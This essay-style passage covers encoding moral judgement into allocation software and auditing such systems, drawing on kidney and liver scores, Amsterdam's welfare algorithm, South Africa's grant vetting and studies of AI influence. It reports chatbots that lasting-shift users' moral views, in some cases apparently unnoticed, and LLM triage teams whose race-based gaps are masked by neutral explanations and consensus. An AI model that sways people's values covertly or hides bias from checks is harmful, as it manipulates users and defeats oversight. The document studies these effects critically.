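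Weights are also a poor way to record a prohibition. Almost all the participants said without prompting that attributes such as race, gender and religion should not count. An encoding can give race a weight of zero and still use a patient's postcode, which may carry much of the same information. Someone who merely finds race uninformative might accept this, but someone who thinks it wrong to favour one race would not.

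The designer can find many of these gaps by asking people, after some of their verdicts, what else they would want to know and whether any comparison seemed wrong to make. If several people ask about the age of the dependents, the designer can add it as a feature. Some reasons, such as an error in a patient's file, are too varied to measure but can be grounds for sending the case to a person. Prohibitions belong in a separate list, so that nobody mistakes them for features that had no effect.

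### Feedback that changes the judge

Building or using an encoding can also change the judgement it is supposed to capture. Balagopalan and colleagues got different answers when they asked about violations than when they asked about facts, and a volunteer at the food charity formed a new view while writing a rule. Showing people a machine's assessment of their values might also change their judgement.

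Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people's moral judgements change when they are told what an AI model has found about their values. The feedback was actually random. Participants chose between two kidney patients, one with a longer life expectancy and the other with more dependents. In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read that an AI model had found they cared a lot about one of these features, and then judged the same pairs again. The feedback had no detectable effect.

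In the next two studies, with 322 and 369 people, the feedback came before any choices about patients. The table shows the average share of choices that favoured the patient with the longer life expectancy.

| Feedback | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| "AI" reports that the person cares more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| "Expert psychologists" report the same | not tested | 60% |

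Only the feedback from the supposed psychologists had a statistically significant effect. The result for AI feedback was borderline in the second study (p = 0.056) and weaker in the third (p = 0.15). Telling people that they cared more about dependents had no clear effect in either study. This is modest evidence that AI feedback can influence moral choices, and it suggests that people may be easier to influence before they have worked out an approach. A designer who wants to show participants a model of their own judgement should first collect the verdicts needed for testing.

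More recent studies found stronger effects when an AI system gave arguments. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often went along with a group's obviously wrong answer. The 165 participants judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. An AI model that explained its answers influenced them about as much as a human majority did. Explanations help people challenge a system, but they can evidently also lead people to accept a bad verdict.

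Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to argue from moral rules and the other from consequences. Participants exchanged an average of about two and a half messages with it per dilemma, then gave their own verdicts. They became more inclined to follow rules after talking to the rule-based version, and more inclined to consider consequences after talking to the other.

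Two weeks later, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in their inclination towards rules, down from 0.90, and by 0.73 in their inclination towards consequences, down from 0.98. Participants were judging the same 20 dilemmas again, so some may have remembered the arguments or their earlier answers. But in a second experiment, the influence extended to opinions on public policy.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that short conversations with a chatbot changed 53 people's moral ratings. On a nine-point scale of immorality, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to about 7.0 when it argued for leniency. The changes were still there two weeks later.

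These figures are hard to interpret because the chatbot argued for strictness when a participant's first rating was low and for leniency when it was high, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this explanation. They also infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, because participants rated the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as equally likeable and convincing. Asking participants directly would have been a better test.

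A score on a doctor's screen cannot respond to objections, so it may have less influence than these chatbots. But even a small influence would distort tests of the encoding. If doctors gradually adopt its verdicts, measured agreement will rise even though the encoding has not improved. Retraining the encoding on those doctors' decisions would then reinforce the shift in their judgement. To detect this shift, doctors can record their own verdicts before seeing the software's, and the hospital can compare these doctors over time with people who never see the software's verdicts.

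### When the score replaces the value

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a slower kind of influence. Value capture begins when a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers an explicit and usually simpler version of those values. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning, without being adapted to their circumstances. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up cancelling dinner with friends to reach the daily target.

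Nguyen's main evidence is a study of American law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings, students often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because schools had different missions. Afterwards, most tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Some were responding to employers who cared about rankings, but a majority seemed to care about the rankings themselves. Nguyen counts only this second attitude as value capture, because people can respond to an incentive while keeping their own values.

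Capture can also happen without anyone changing how they describe their values. Nguyen calls this application capture and gives the example of academics who still say they care about truth but judge their own articles by citation counts. Similarly, a hospital committee might still say that kidneys should be allocated fairly but judge the fairness of each allocation only by the score. If the score had no feature for a lost file, the committee would gradually stop regarding lost files as a matter of fairness.

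A warning that the score is incomplete may not prevent this. A United Nations committee published the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report on what the index left out. Governments largely ignored the report and tried to improve their rank, even though a higher rank brought no concrete reward.

Nguyen accepts some uses of simple measures. Someone who counts steps is still acting on their own values if they ask after a few months whether they feel healthier, and change the target if they do not. The US lung network did something similar when it saw that its score disadvantaged patients with blood type O and changed the formula. A captured network would have called the allocation fair because everyone was scored by the same formula.

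The evidence for value capture comes from areas such as education and government, so extending the idea to encoded moral judgement is a prediction. The argument is also weaker when a decision affects other people. Nguyen regrets that ready-made values are not tailored to the person who adopts them, but a kidney patient has good reason not to want the criteria tailored to each doctor's personality. Nguyen accepts that the clarity and stability of shared measures can outweigh their drawbacks. For an organ score they often will, if somebody regularly checks the results against the reasons for having the score.

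### Telling correction from distortion

An encoding can improve on human judgement by leaving out errors and biases. Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists were usually more accurate than the psychologists themselves because they left out random errors. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed hoped that AI would correct their biases, such as a parent's tendency to favour patients with dependents. Writing a judgement down can also improve it. Several interviewees revised their views when they had to give reasons, and an inconsistency is easier to notice in a list of rules than in many separate decisions.

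Another interviewee liked the idea that a computer could do "the cold math" and spare people from feeling guilty. That could help a doctor who has to make such decisions every week, but it could also make the doctor less likely to notice when something is wrong with a case, so relief at handing over a decision is not evidence that the software decides it better.

A change is a correction if the people whose judgement it alters would accept it after considering the case and the reasons on both sides, and if their acceptance does not depend on the software's authority. A designer can test for this in four steps:

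1. Collect cases in which the encoding and a person disagree, and mix in some in which they agree.
2. Some weeks later, show the person each case again with a reason for each patient, without revealing their earlier verdict or the software's.
3. Ask which patient should get the kidney and why, then present a new case to which the same reason applies.
4. Put the same cases to people who have never used the system.

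Hiding the source matters because people may defer to a machine or defend their earlier answer out of pride. The new case tests whether the person really holds the reason they gave. People who have never used the system serve as a comparison group because its verdicts have not influenced them.

| What the encoding removed or changed | Sign of correction | Sign of distortion |
|---|---|---|
| An exception to the person's usual pattern | They reverse it on review and call it a slip | They point to a fact that the encoding lacks |
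| Hesitation | More time or information leads them to the encoding's verdict | They still want a coin flip, or refuse to compare |
| A consideration they had used | They would not defend it to the patient who lost | The designer dropped it because it was hard to measure |
| Their view of what is fair | They give a reason that people who have not used the system also find convincing | They can defend the new view only by citing the score |

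Suppose a participant gave the kidney to patient B, the encoding chose A, and she is asked to choose again. If she picks A and says she must have misread the waiting times, the encoding corrected a mistake. If she picks B again because a hospital lost B's file, and makes the same allowance for another patient with a lost file, the encoding left out part of her judgement.

People can also hold on to a prejudice after careful thought. If most participants would still reject a patient because of race, the encoding should ignore race even though it then departs from their considered judgement. The test above only shows whether an encoding matches that judgement, so a hospital that overrules it needs a separate moral argument. The hospital should publish that argument and not present the result as what the public wanted.

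## Auditing a system in use

Volunteers can tell a hospital whether an encoding matches their considered judgement, but not what happens to patients once doctors rely on it. To find that out, an auditor has to examine real decisions. The work can go in this order:

1. Establish what the makers told the software to predict or maximise, and compare that with what the institution says it wants.
2. List the people it affects, including those who give up before applying and those whom an earlier filter removes.
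3. Compare how often each kind of mistake happens to different groups.
4. Check whether someone can contest a result, with what evidence, and before whom.
5. Find out who has the authority to change the system, and whether they have ever used it.

An auditor's access determines how many of these steps they can complete. In the best-documented cases, that access ranged from full patient records to summary tables that a city agreed to produce.

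### Cost in place of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that a large US academic hospital used to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The researchers had about as much access as an auditor could hope for: the software's inputs, its risk scores, and the later health and medical costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling any patient above the 55th percentile.

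The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost the following year. Cost was a proxy, a quantity used in place of the real goal because it is easier to measure. It seemed a reasonable choice because sick people cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. However, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers that poor patients face in getting care and lower trust in doctors among Black patients. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

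The most obvious checks would have missed the bias. The software did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were accurate for both groups, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with illness, which the software did not predict.

The researchers' best-known figure comes from a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap, not what better software would have achieved. To test that, they trained three new models in the same way on different targets.

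| What the model predicts | Black share of the highest-risk 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flare up | 26.7% |

Changing the target therefore nearly doubled the Black share, and the model that predicted illness still identified expensive patients fairly well. The 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted cost.

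The study also tested a common defence of such software, that a person makes the final decision. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors may have corrected a little of the bias but left most of it in place.

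Only the manufacturer could change the software for every hospital that used it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined health and cost. With this target, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score fell by 84%.

### Five years of benefit from a new liver

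The software that predicted cost had the wrong target by its maker's own standards. An auditor of the UK's liver transplant score faces a harder problem, because people can reasonably disagree about whether its target is wrong.

Before 2018, donated livers were allocated to hospitals by region, and each hospital offered them to patients according to estimated need. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes the national scheme that replaced this. One statistical model predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, another predicts survival after a transplant, and the Transplant Benefit Score combines the two predictions. The researchers simulated the results on patients whose records they had not used to build the models.

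The score counts only the next five years, which can work against younger patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 4 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 2 years without and 12 with. Over five years, the younger patient gains 1 year and the older one gains 3, so the older patient gets the liver. Over their whole lives, the younger patient would gain 36 years and the older one 10.

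Livers shifted from younger to older patients after the scheme began, but death rates evened out across age groups and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. The scheme made allocation fairer if fairness means an equal chance of surviving the wait, but younger patients have a strong complaint if it means giving everyone a chance to reach old age. The five-year limit has a practical justification, since predictions get less reliable further ahead, but choosing it is also a moral decision, which an auditor checking only the accuracy of the predictions would miss.

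A patient could ask a doctor to check the facts behind her score, but correcting them would not change the five-year limit. To change the limit, she would have to know it exists and persuade the organisation that runs the scheme, much as patients with blood type O depended on the US network to correct its lung score. In a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argue for transparency on the grounds that patients and doctors should be able to understand the basis of a decision.

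### Four ways to measure wrongful suspicion

Amsterdam tried to address fairness before its software affected anyone. Its Smart Check model screened welfare applications and flagged those that seemed worth investigating. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent eight months examining the result for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

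The model used 15 features, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. The city had trained it on past investigations, so it learned what counted as suspicious from caseworkers' labels, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. The table compares how the first version treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
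| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model seems harsher on non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and harsher on Dutch applicants in the last. These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When those rates differ, an imperfect model cannot treat both groups equally by all four measures. The rates may also reflect bias, because caseworkers could have been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants.

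The city chose to equalise the second row because investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a defensible moral choice, and the city made it openly. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be flagged wrongly, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be flagged wrongly as those with a Western one.

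To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases that had needed investigating, and did the opposite for the other cases. Most of the gap between the two groups disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

In the live pilot of 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than staff at finding applications that needed one. The city shelved it that November. The extra investigations probably came from a threshold that was too low, since more than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while staff normally flagged only about 7% of applicants.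 Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias reversed.

The process was still unfair after the city dropped the model. When the city examined its manual process, it found that caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly investigate women than men. An audit of the software alone would have had no baseline for comparison.

Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse instead designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the totals were detailed enough to calculate all four measures at each stage, including the measures the city had not tried to equalise.

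An auditor who relied on official descriptions would have learned much less. *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check, marks the system as out of use. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists better judgement than staff and more equal treatment among the system's advantages, and it omits the pilot's results. It describes the employees who would review each flag but mentions no way for an applicant to challenge one.

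### Appeals without new evidence

A court can demand explanations that an outside researcher cannot. In January 2025 a South African High Court judge ruled on the automated vetting for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults who cannot support themselves. The judgment, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), covers the rules behind the software as well as its mistakes.

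The vetting had two main parts. Software searched for each applicant in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also added up the month's deposits in the applicant's bank account, and the agency refused anyone who had received more than R624. Deposits counted whatever they were for, and Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on someone else's behalf.

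People with income above the limit did not qualify, and the program counted any deposit as income. Judge Twala held that "income" meant money received regularly from work or investments, and that "financial support", the other ground for refusal, covered only support the applicant had a right to receive. The software had therefore consistently applied a much harsher rule to millions of people than the one the judge found in the law.

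Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because they still listed people who had stopped studying or claiming insurance. The government said that applicants should keep their own records up to date. Twala called this absurd because the databases belonged to the government. Applicants could appeal, but the rules barred them from submitting new evidence, so someone whom the software had mistaken for a current student could not send proof that she had left college. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

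*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups that brought the case now put the database error rate at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99%. Both figures come from one side of the dispute. When the people appealing cannot correct the facts, a high rejection rate is very weak evidence that the first decisions were usually right.

The effect of the automation alone is hard to measure. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when stricter rules took effect. Those rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the automation cannot account for the whole fall. The government later raised the limit to R624 to settle another case.

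Twala went further than a statistical audit could by asking why the government kept using checks it knew were faulty. About 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit, but the government had budgeted for 10.5 million. He concluded that the checks were intended to keep eligible people out and save money. The National Treasury disputed this. It argued that a grant on this scale needed protection against fraud, that no other method could verify income as reliably, and that the country could not afford to pay many more people. The last argument may be true, but it is a reason to openly set a lower limit, not to refuse people because a database is out of date.

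The ruling declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and ordered the government to accept applications in person, among other changes. The government appealed. *South Africa* (Damons, 2026), a report of the hearing on 25 August 2026, describes the Treasury's warning that the changes could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether people without phones or internet access could use the system. They had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

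### When one word changes the decision

An auditor who can run the software can also use paired tests. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran them on teams of language models that assessed emergency patients. These were research systems that no hospital was using.

The researchers took 120 cases from real emergency records and changed only the word for the patient's race. They gave the cases to teams made up of five copies of the same model. The copies first judged each case separately, then read some or all of the others' answers over two rounds of discussion, and a final step turned the answers into one decision. The researchers tested five models in four team designs, which differed in whose answers each copy could read.

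In all 20 combinations, the teams on average judged the Black version of a patient more urgent than the White version. The average gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale, because most patients received the same decision in both versions. In a rerun with two of the models, 62 of 720 pairs received different decisions. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since the models' answers vary a little each time. But chance does not explain the direction of the gap, which favoured the Black version in 57 of 60 runs and was exactly zero in the other three.

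The teams would have passed the usual checks. Their ratings matched the urgency that hospital staff had recorded about equally well for both versions. Each decision looked reasonable by itself, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind the 62 differing pairs mentioned race. Discussion also removed disagreement that could have served as a warning. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version a full level more urgent than the White one, but after one round of discussion all five agreed. Wang and colleagues call this disparity laundering, because a biased result ends up looking like a neutral consensus.

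Neither telling the final step to be fair nor deleting every mention of race from its input changed the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level. By then, race had already influenced the numbers that the copies passed on. Asking each copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Wang and colleagues propose giving each copy a version of the patient with a different race, so that the team has to reconcile the versions. They also report a simpler remedy, which is to withhold the patient's race from every copy. This makes the gap zero by design and leaves accuracy about the same, though other details in real records may still reveal race.

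An emergency department has a limited number of beds and doctors, so giving Black patients more urgent care would make White patients with identical symptoms wait longer. This may seem a fair correction for worse care elsewhere, but a hospital that wants to make that correction should decide to do so openly.

Paired tests can also miss bias. Changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the health-risk software's scores, because race was not an input. The software's bias became visible when its scores were compared with actual illness. Comparing accuracy between groups failed to reveal the bias in the triage teams. An auditor with time for only one method should at least know which kind of fault that method cannot find.

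### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest requirements, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that set out practical steps for meeting their legal duties.

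The stand-alone group includes software used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Providers will have to examine their training data for bias, keep records of how the system works and what it does, and allow people to oversee it. For most stand-alone systems, however, the provider checks its own compliance. The amendment also widens the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. That should help a city audit itself, but it would not have given Lighthouse Reports the individual records it lacked.

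Until the new dates, people in the EU have to rely on other laws. Data protection law, for example, restricts important decisions made by software alone and gives people a right to contest them. A system like Smart Check, which only recommends investigations that staff then carry out, may fall outside that protection.

New York City's requirement is much narrower, but it already applies. Lighthouse Reports notes that since July 2023, employers there have needed a bias audit before using AI to screen job applicants. The main calculation is an impact ratio, which divides the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio. It also does not require the auditor to check whether the people selected are good at the job, so software that chose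 candidates at random would do very well on this measure.

An impact ratio would also have shown no bias against Black patients in the health-risk software. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients above the automatic cut-off, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. Given how ill they were, it should have selected them even more often. An impact ratio cannot show this because it does not take need into account.

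Both laws also leave out people who never reach the software. An audit of the South African grant based on completed applications would have missed everyone who could not apply online.

### Whether auditors should question the goal

Critics object that auditors who work this way accept an institution's goal as given. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that preventing discrimination means addressing its deeper causes rather than adding some optimisation afterwards. She suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud than to detect it. She finds it difficult to say whether governments should give up fraud-detection algorithms altogether.

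Smart Check illustrates the objection. The city's fairness tests measured only how suspicion was distributed among people who had applied for welfare. The city could have used much of the same data to look for residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied, but comparing error rates would not have revealed this option. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a kidney score treats drinkers exactly as the public wants without asking whether drinking should count.

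The best reply is that narrow audits are practical to carry out and enforce. An auditor can compare error rates in a few months, and a regulator can order a company to fix a specific gap. The health-risk study led to an 84% reduction in the measured bias without anyone having to agree on what makes a health system just. By contrast, the South African groups challenged the government's purpose as well as its methods. They went to court in July 2023, won in January 2025, and were still waiting for the appeal's outcome almost two years later.

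The reply is a good reason to require narrow audits, but not to require only those. An auditor can examine part of the goal without taking a moral position, by comparing what the institution says it wants with what its software optimises. That comparison exposed the use of cost in place of need, and it requires no more expertise than a table of error rates. Whether the stated goal is right is a question for courts, legislatures and the people affected. Auditors can help them by reporting who chose the goal and which alternatives were rejected. An institution should not cite a passed audit as evidence that its goal is fair if nobody examined the goal.

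### The documents an auditor needs

An auditor should ask for these documents at the start and report any that the institution cannot or will not provide.

| Document | What it allows the auditor to check |
|---|---|
| Statement of purpose, with minutes or memos showing who approved it and what they rejected | Whether the software pursues what the institution says it wants |
| Exact definition of the target, formula, weights, thresholds and time limits | Whether a proxy such as cost, or a limit such as five years, decides a moral question |
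| Sources and dates of the training data, with the instructions given to the people who labelled it | Whether the software has copied past bias or relies on records that are out of date |
| Eligibility filters, with the numbers of people excluded and of applications abandoned | Who never reaches the software |
| Log of inputs, software version, output and final human decision for each case | Whether staff correct the software or simply follow it |
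| Outcomes measured independently of the software, including for some people it did not select | Whether people with the same score have the same need, and whom the software misses |
| Error rates for each group by several measures, before and after any correction | Whether fixing one gap has opened another |
| Results of paired tests on the complete system | Whether race or another forbidden feature changes the final decision |
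| Results of the previous process, whether manual or automated | Whether the software is better or worse than what it replaced |
| Notices sent to applicants, rules of evidence for appeals, and appeal results | Whether someone can correct a wrong fact and get a new decision |
| Impact assessments, pilot plans and pilot results | Whether the institution foresaw the problems, and whether it set conditions for stopping |
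| Contracts and a dated record of changes | Who can change the system, whose consent they need, and how they responded to earlier faults |
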